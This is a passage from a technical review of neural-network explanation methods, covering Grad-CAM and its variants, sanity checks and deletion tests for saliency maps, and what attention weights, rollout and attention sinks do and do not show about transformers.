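A heatmap also depends on the layer it comes from. In a 200-layer ResNet, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heatmap changed little between most neighbouring layers, but changed more where the network reduces the spatial resolution of its feature maps.

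In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers instead of choosing one layer. They cap extreme layer weights so that no single layer dominates. On DenseNet-121, the overlap with the objects' outlines rose from 39.0% to 46.8%. The 46.8% is an upper limit, because they picked the cap that gave the best result for each image, which requires knowing the true outline. The method still averages the gradients within each layer, including early layers where this can do harm.

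The coarse grid limits what a heatmap can show about small objects. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, estimate how many grid cells an object covers by multiplying its share of the image by the number of cells in the grid. If an object covers fewer than about four cells, the position of the heatmap's brightest point depends heavily on how the object lines up with the grid. In their brain scans, pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 cells of an 8 × 8 grid. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of these scans, although the classifier identified this type of tumour almost perfectly. A heatmap that misses a small lesion is therefore weak evidence that the network ignored it.

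*JAFAR* (2025) uses a separate trained network to enlarge the coarse feature maps from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 before applying Grad-CAM. The resulting heatmaps have sharper outlines and fewer artefacts. But the enlarging network adds the extra detail, so a sharp outline does not show that the classifier used that detail.

Rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 causes further problems. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the rescaled values have no intuitive meaning and that outliers can distort them. A single very high value makes the rest of the map look dim. Eshghi and colleagues report that thresholds based on a map's maximum, which programs use to draw boxes around objects, can be unstable.

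Rescaling also hides how strongly the network favoured a class. The network classified the altered photograph as an airliner, yet the map for "boxer" still covered the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is compatible with the map not reflecting the size of the score. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ for "boxer" only requires the airliner score to be about 46 higher than the boxer score. The network may have detected the dog as well as before, while the noise pushed the airliner score far above the boxer score. The map can then locate the features that favour "boxer" without showing how much they counted in the final answer.

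One remedy is to use a common brightness scale for a set of heatmaps. When *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) applied such a scale to Grad-CAM, the maps faded as the network's confidence fell, though maps from the other methods it compared did not.

The noise in the airliner example was designed to change the network's answer, but an attacker can also target the explanation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work, not focused on CAM methods, in which imperceptible changes to images altered the saliency map but not the predicted class. Heo, Joo and Moon showed in 2019 that developers can also train a network to give misleading Grad-CAM maps.

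### Recent repairs to the weights

Researchers are still proposing replacements for Grad-CAM's averaged weights. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) criticises the averaging for missing small or faint features, and proposes a method that adapts to each input. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) sets the lowest values in a gradient-based heatmap to zero, then merges it with a map made by masking regions of the image. Zeroing the lowest values removes faint noise, but it would not have removed the false patch in the example at the start of this section, because that patch was the brightest.

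To deal with the ambiguity of softmax, Oh and Noh train a second output branch that gives each class a separate yes-or-no score. They leave the original network unchanged and draw the heatmap from the new branch. To test this, they masked each image with its heatmap and measured how far the class score fell. On photographs of cars, the average drop for Grad-CAM with VGG-16 shrank from 56.1% to 10.0%, but the drop for CAM with the same type of network grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. Another drawback is that the heatmap reflects the new branch, which may weight the feature maps differently from the classifier that makes the prediction.

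SVD-Fusion CAM, by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, is designed to address the averaging fault. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per grid position and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces every column with its average. SVD-Fusion CAM instead uses singular value decomposition, which splits the table into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. It keeps the strongest pattern or the strongest few, and multiplies the feature maps by the result at each grid position. It can then combine the heatmaps from a coarse and a finer layer.

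They prove that Grad-CAM's averaged table is never closer to the true gradients than a table built from the single strongest pattern. HiResCAM keeps all the patterns, so by this measure it has no error at all. The argument for discarding some of them rests on how well the heatmaps locate objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested this on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs:

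| Method | Brightest point in tumour | Brightest point in object (photographs) | Overlap with object's box (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 91.4% | 34.8% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 25.8% | 91.2% | 29.0% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 94.7% | 26.1% |

When it uses only one layer, the new method places the brightest point about as well as HiResCAM. The large gain on brain scans comes from adding the finer grid, which helps most with small objects. On the photographs, the new method's overlap scores are worse than Grad-CAM's. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the objects, which fill 44% of the image on average, so a diffuse heatmap covers more of the box.

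These figures measure localisation, which may differ from faithfulness for some of the scans. Gliomas and meningiomas, two types of brain tumour, covered similar areas on average, but the brightest point in the two-layer version's map fell inside 75.1% of the meningiomas and only 23.6% of the gliomas. Gliomas have indistinct edges and swelling around them, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use signs outside the annotated outline.

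## How heatmaps are tested against the model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues could show that Grad-CAM was wrong because they had built a network that could not use part of the image. For an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance which regions it uses, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. They change the network and check whether the heatmap changes too, or they change the image and check whether the class score changes as expected from the heatmap.

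### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that change the network. One, the weight test, replaces learned weights with random ones. They re-initialised the layers one after another, from output to input, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step. They also re-initialised single layers and left the others intact.

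In the label test, researchers train a second network of the same design on the same images with shuffled labels. This network has to memorise the labels because they are unrelated to the images. If diagnoses were shuffled among CT scans and the heatmaps stayed the same, the heatmaps could not have shown how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 steps. The smaller networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test covered only these two simple datasets. The networks in this test learned more than 95% of the shuffled training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

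The researchers compared heatmaps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one on the signed values and one on the absolute values. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. Guided backpropagation also still highlighted most of the digit in a network trained on shuffled labels. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result on Inception v3. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after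 several more layers were randomized.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than this summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to their originals as did the maps from the two methods that failed.

### Why an edge detector can look convincing

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some saliency maps. They explain the resemblance with a network that has one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a final sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are above zero. That pattern is the same throughout an evenly coloured area and changes at an edge, so the gradient is constant within the area and changes at the edge.

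A single row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 shows the effect. The filter doubles each pixel's value and subtracts that of its right-hand neighbour, which gives 1, 1, 1, −3, 5, 5, 5. The ReLU sets the −3 to zero, and the network adds up the rest. The gradient of this sum is −1 and 2 at the two pixels beside the edge, and 1 at every other pixel except the two ends of the row. The map therefore marks the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find it.

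Objects in photographs typically have strong outlines, so a map of edges covers the object and seems to confirm that the network used it. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The guided backpropagation map from the trained network looks almost the same as the map from a network with random weights. Both show the bones in detail, and a doctor could easily find either one plausible.

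### What passing and failing imply

The weight test rests on a short argument:

1. A faithful heatmap depends on what the network uses.
2. Replacing the learned weights changes what the network uses.
3. A faithful heatmap must therefore change when random weights replace the learned ones.
4. The maps from guided backpropagation do not change.
5. Those maps are therefore not faithful.

If the premises hold, failing the test is strong evidence against a method. A method that produces nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one is unlikely to produce different maps for a faulty network and a sound one, which is what someone looking for faults needs.

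Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because an unfaithful map can also change. A program that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would pass. Grad-CAM passes, yet it highlighted the strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use.

Several critics accept the first premise but question whether the maps really stay the same and whether random weights always change what a faithful map should show.

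### How similar the maps really are

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a paper by Adebayo's group, reported a rank correlation of nearly 1 between integrated-gradients maps from trained and randomised networks. In a response, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the high correlation to two choices in the paper's analysis.

One problem was that the comparison included pixels whose heatmap score is zero by definition. Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel that matches the neutral starting image, which was black, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers, each as long as an MNIST image, have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the entries is set to zero in both. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not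 black, the correlation dropped to about 0.4.

The other choice was to take absolute values. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero. For example, the heatmap values on parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the weights were randomized.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addresses this criticism by reporting signed and absolute values separately. But the visual problem remains when a paper prints a map without signs. Sundararajan and Taly stress that they have not shown such maps to be trustworthy, only that the earlier analysis did not show them to be untrustworthy.

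The remaining correlation of 0.4 arises because integrated gradients multiplies the accumulated gradients by the difference between the image and the starting image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this multiplication in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. The SSIM between the original map and the map from an Inception network with random weights then fell by roughly half. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the visible structure comes directly from the image.

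They also found that integrated gradients was sensitive to the weights of a text classifier, even with the multiplication by the input. A word's importance is the sum of the values for all the numbers in its vector, so positive and negative values tend to cancel and little of the input's structure remains. A method that fails on photographs therefore does not necessarily fail on text.

### Whether the maps ought to change

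Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide the result of a sanity check. A trained network responds to the digit in an MNIST image because the task requires it, but a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. Correct maps for the two networks could then look alike.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps for a random and a trained network would differ. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of classes, which included "espresso", so the network had to ignore the other photograph. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on such pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso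 for the fine-tuned one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed on this task, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, so its failure elsewhere does not prove that it always ignores the model. But its maps barely change when each photograph shows one centred object, so the result does little to reassure researchers who work with such images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that if both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass a careful version of the test, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

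Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began by showing that two kinds of test rank heatmap methods differently. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the regions ranked highest in each heatmap with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, although it does worse than both on tests that randomise the network's weights.

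SSIM depends on how closely two patches vary together, so it is near zero whenever one map is noise. Plain gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so they score very well for changing. Smooth maps don't have this advantage, which may be part of the reason Grad-CAM scored poorly by SSIM in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

The other explanation is that random weights leave part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above them. A faithful map should therefore leave the grass dark both before and after the upper weights are randomised. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry information around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed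 similar.

Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain important. Suppose random weights multiply two groups with the same number of values, and the values in one group are at least five times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if the total contribution of the group with larger values is positive, the other group's contribution equals or exceeds it in at most about 6% of cases. Regions that produce strong responses in the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output, whatever the upper weights are.

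Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, but cannot rank methods that pass. Their own blurring test does not fully restore confidence in guided backpropagation, because networks often rely on edges and texture. A map of edges could therefore predict well which regions matter even if it hardly depended on the particular network.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) tries to repair the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in two ways. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, instead of comparing two maps, so the result doesn't depend on SSIM or on the order in which layers are randomised. An earlier version, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reports that these changes make the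 test more reliable. A pass still doesn't show that the heatmap marked the right region, since a wrong heatmap can also become more complex under randomisation.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Deletion and insertion tests change the image and keep the network fixed. A deletion test removes pixels or patches, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the heatmap ranks the regions correctly, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the brightest regions first, so a good heatmap gives a large area.

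Suppose an image has four patches and the network gives its class a probability of 0.9. Removing patch A lowers this by 0.5, B by 0.2 and C by 0.1, while D has no effect. One heatmap ranks the patches in the right order and another ranks them in reverse:

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
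| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

To get the area, we average each pair of neighbouring probabilities and then take the mean of the four averages. A random order would score 0.50 on average. Without this random control, it is hard to tell whether an area of 0.40 is good.

The test's weakness is that a program can't remove pixels from a photograph, only replace them, often with black. If the network was trained on whole photographs, nothing in its training makes its output reliable on images with black squares, and the squares' sharp edges may resemble features it has learned. The probability may then fall because the image is unlike the training images rather than because useful evidence is missing.

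In the example, suppose a black patch anywhere in the image lowers the probability to 0.1. Both orders of removal then give the probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and an area of 0.20. The worst possible heatmap therefore gets the same excellent score as the best one.

Hooker and colleagues' ROAR benchmark ("remove and retrain") removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images as well as the test images, then trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has been trained on images with these gaps, any loss of accuracy should come from missing information. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several explanation methods did little better in this test than a random ranking.

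But ROAR tests a retrained network, while the heatmap explains the original one. If ROAR removed the snow from the photographs of wolves, the new network might learn to use another feature of the background. Its accuracy would then stay high, and a heatmap that had correctly marked the snow would get a poor score. The shape of the gaps can also reveal the class. A later method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each gap with values estimated from the neighbouring pixels. The altered image looks less strange, and the original network can classify it without retraining.

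### A test of the tests on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues examined how much the choice of replacement matters in medical images. They trained a transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans with several explanation methods and four kinds of replacement. The first two were black and white values outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The third was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged but stops the transformer from taking information from the removed patches.

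The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients for the class.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
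| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead over random grew to 0.176. A researcher who used only black patches might have concluded that none of the heatmaps were related to the network.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their figures support a narrower claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with every replacement, and the differences between them were well within the margins of error. The largest change was in whether the test could distinguish a heatmap from a random order.

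Draelos and Carin's proof about HiResCAM covers networks that end in one linear layer after the feature maps. This transformer processes each slice of the scan and then combines the slices in a second transformer, so the proof does not apply here and HiResCAM's poor result does not contradict it.

The study also shows that comparing Grad-CAM with plain attention maps is unfair, because Grad-CAM produces a map for a particular class, while a plain attention map is the same for every class. To remove this difference, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. With attention masking, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for attention weights from the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over attention maps in this test therefore came from information about the class.

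These results come from one dataset and a network with an accuracy of 57%. Heatmaps of a weak network can still be faithful to it, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger network.

### Sharper maps with worse scores

Two other papers compare Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, whose heatmaps are more compact. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used a similar network to identify diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Both papers tested the heatmaps on 200 images and replaced removed pixels with blurred ones.

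They also report the average drop in the network's confidence when the heatmap masks the image.

| Images and method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Hand signs, random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
| Plants, Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 | 41.5% |
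| Plants, Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 | 61.6% |
| Plants, random order | 0.225 | 0.902 | – |

On the hand signs, Grad-CAM did best in every comparison. Its maps covered the whole hand and slightly beyond, while those of Grad-CAM++ stayed close to the fingers. Ahmed and Syfullah infer that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so the sharper maps leave out some of that evidence.

The average drop is weak support for this because it favours broad heatmaps. A map that was bright everywhere would leave the image unchanged and get a perfect score of 0%. Deletion and insertion depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, so Grad-CAM's better scores on them are stronger evidence.

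Grad-CAM did less well on the plant images. Grad-CAM++ scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion, but a random order beat both by a wide margin. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to leaves that fill most of the frame, so plenty of evidence remains after the brightest region is removed. They consider insertion and the average drop more informative for such images. The explanation is reasonable, but they offer it after seeing the results, and Grad-CAM beat a random order on insertion by only 0.03. The two papers also share two authors and use very similar networks, so they are not independent evidence about Grad-CAM in general.

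Both papers also ran the weight test. After they randomised the last stage of the network and the layers above it, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform. The plant maps therefore passed the weight test, even though they did worse than chance on deletion.

### Finding the lesion is a different test

Many medical studies compare a heatmap with an outline drawn by a doctor. Like the ImageNet tests of Grad-CAM, this comparison measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

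*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologist who served as the human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologist was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as expected from Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

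In the breast MRI study, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in Poolpol and colleagues' example of a malignant scan. Grad-CAM did as well as or better than every other method in the deletion and insertion tests with attention masking, although its map of that scan was more diffuse than the others and a reader judging by eye might have ranked it last.

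## What attention weights measure

Attention maps, unlike Grad-CAM heatmaps, need no gradients. How a transformer computes and uses its attention weights determines what these maps can show.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned matrices. The results are three shorter lists called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, the head compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each token j. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

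aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The head's output for token i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

For an input of n tokens, the weights form an n × n matrix. Row i contains the weights that the head uses to update token i, and column j contains the weights that token j receives. Each row sums to 1 because the softmax divides by the total. Models that generate text apply a causal mask, which sets each token's weights on later tokens to zero.

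Every head in every layer has its own matrix. The base version of BERT, a language model from 2018 without a causal mask, has 12 layers of 12 heads and therefore produces 144 matrices for one input. With 128 tokens, that makes about 2.4 million weights. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128 heads, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

### From hundreds of matrices to one picture

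The simplest option is to show a single head. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) searched BERT for heads whose largest weights follow grammar. In one head, the largest weight from a direct object went to its verb 86.8% of the time. In another, the largest weight from a determiner such as "the" went to the right noun 94.3% of the time. But no head did well on grammar as a whole. The best was right for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. An accurate picture of one head may therefore reveal little about the whole model. The model has 144 heads, so it is also easy to find one that fits a given explanation.

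Averaging over heads avoids this choice. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) averages the class token's row in the last layer. But the average hides specialised heads. If one of 12 heads gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.01 each, the mean is only 0.08. The average also counts every head equally, regardless of how much each affects the output.

A third option is to add up each column, which gives the total attention a token receives. Take this matrix for three tokens:

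[0.6, 0.3, 0.1; 0.5, 0.4, 0.1; 0.7, 0.2, 0.1]

The column sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, which average 1. The average attention received is 1 for every model and every input, because the n rows each sum to 1 and their total, n, is spread over n columns. Only the distribution of that attention over the tokens can be informative.

Column sums give the total attention each token receives, without showing which tokens it came from. In a model with a causal mask, they are also biased towards early tokens, which more tokens can attend to. For example, if each of four tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the column sums are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Multiplying row i by i and then averaging the unmasked entries in each column removes this bias, since evenly spread attention then gives 1 in every column.

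### Attention rollout

These three pictures each cover a single layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace information through all the layers back to the input. They average the heads in each layer to get one matrix W. Because a layer adds its attention output to the list the token already has, they mix W with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part that stays in place:

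A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

They then multiply the matrices of all the layers, from last to first:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Entry (i, j) of R is an estimate of how much of input token j has reached position i.

Suppose a model has two layers and an input of two tokens. In layer 2, token 1 gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to token 2. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection, makes token 1's row in A₂ [0.6, 0.4]. Let A₁ be [0.7, 0.3; 0.1, 0.9]. Information from input token 2 can reach position 1 by two paths. It can move in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which contributes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. It can also stay at position 2 in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rollout value is the sum, 0.54, while the attention weight in the last layer alone is 0.8. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*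 (2022) gives the same sum over paths for three tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights. For a sentiment classifier, they compared both with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09.

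*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes the rollout paper for comparing rollout only with raw attention and not with other explanation methods. Rollout also gives the same map for every class, so the 2020 paper proposes a class-specific method that combines relevance scores with gradients.

Rollout loses the differences between heads and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. It also treats attention as supplying half of each token's new vector, but the actual share depends on the size of the attention output. That size can't be calculated from a head's weights alone, because they are only one of the two factors that determine the head's output.

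### Weight is not contribution

The other factor is the vector that each weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as a sum of weighted vectors, one per token. Each vector is the token's value after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They measure a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, which is the weight times the vector's length. For example:

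| Token | Weight | Length of vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An attention map would highlight token 1, which contributes least. Most of the output comes from token 2.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. For most tokens, weight and length were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. For the separator token, which marks the end of each piece of text in BERT's input, the correlation was −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights were not systematically different, so a map of weights alone tends to overstate how much common words contribute.

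Vector length is also a limited measure. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and a large contribution to one head's output may still have no effect on the final answer.

Very different attention maps can also produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first map highlights the middle token and the second highlights the outer two, but the rest of the network receives the same number. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proves that such alternatives generally exist when an input has at least two more tokens than each value vector has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so this applies to most paragraphs.

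For a given input, the network still computes only one of these sets of weights. The proof matters because part of the visible pattern may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues subtract that part and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak at the separator token. But effective attention weights can be negative, so they can't be read as shares.

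### Later layers attend to mixtures

Attention weights measure how much one word attends to another only in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at position 5 also contains information from other positions, so a weight on that position doesn't measure attention to the fifth word alone. Labelling the rows and columns of an attention map with words obscures this.

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each hidden vector in BERT came from the input token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different token was the largest contributor for 30% of tokens. Inputs averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is well above an equal share, but most of the estimated contribution at a typical position came from other tokens.

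A simple linear model, followed by a search for the nearest input word, correctly identified 93% of the original words from the last layer's vectors. The labels on a late layer's attention map therefore still match the positions, but a large weight on "Paris" may have transferred information about the rest of the sentence.

### Attention sinks in text

Tokens with little meaning, such as separators, full stops or the first token of a text, dominate many attention maps. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 210 studies, that a sink must both receive a large weight and carry little information relevant to the task. One criterion they describe requires a column sum, the total weight a token receives, to be far above the average, for example by a factor of 1,000. Since the average is 1 and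 no column sum can exceed the number of tokens, that threshold can't detect a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to the separator token. Their inputs had up to 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the pair about 1.6%. Over 90% of the separators' own attention also went to separators, so they were collecting little from the text. This is evidence against the explanation that separators collect information about the whole passage for other tokens to use.

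Clark and colleagues suggest instead that a head attending to the separator is in effect doing nothing. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, most words other than nouns attend to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients of BERT's training loss with respect to the weights on separators are also very small, so slightly changing those weights would hardly affect BERT's predictions. A head can do nothing in this way because of the short vectors Kobayashi and colleagues found. Its weights must sum to 1, but if most of the weight falls on a very short vector, the head adds almost nothing.

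In language models that generate text, the usual attention sink is the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found how much these models depend on it when they tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. They measured the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, which is the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict. It was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

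A sink can therefore add little to the output and still be essential. If the first token has a weight of 0.9, deleting it makes the softmax scale up the remaining weights tenfold, so a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a great deal. Removing the sink from an attention map and rescaling the rest distorts the map in the same way. If the sink had a weight of 0.95, a weight of 0.03 would become 0.6, making an almost inactive head look selective.

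Attention sinks also make data faults harder to find. Heavy attention to newline tokens in a model trained on noisy labels is evidence of a data fault only if a comparable model trained on clean labels doesn't show it.

### Why sinks form

Xiao and colleagues give two reasons why heads attend strongly to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The softmax forces each head to distribute a total weight of 1 even when no token is relevant, and the first token can take the excess because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports the first reason with an experiment on models with a billion parameters. Replacing the softmax with a function whose weights do not have to sum to 1 reduced a measure of how many heads attend strongly to the first token from 45.11% to 2.46%, and the models predicted text about as well as they did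 with the softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax models need sinks for tasks in which they must respond only when a trigger appears.

Barbero and colleagues argue that doing nothing is useful because repeated averaging tends to make all the tokens' lists alike, and sinks slow this down. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens if they had removed the start-of-text token. Their theory predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens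 and common after training on longer ones.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the attention sink in GPT-2 and notes that other models lack one or another of these components but still have sinks. A fix that works for one design may therefore not work for another.

### Background patches and registers

Vision transformers often give large attention weights to a few patches of plain background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these weights to tokens whose vectors have unusually large norms. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, these high-norm tokens made up 2.37% of all tokens. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours.

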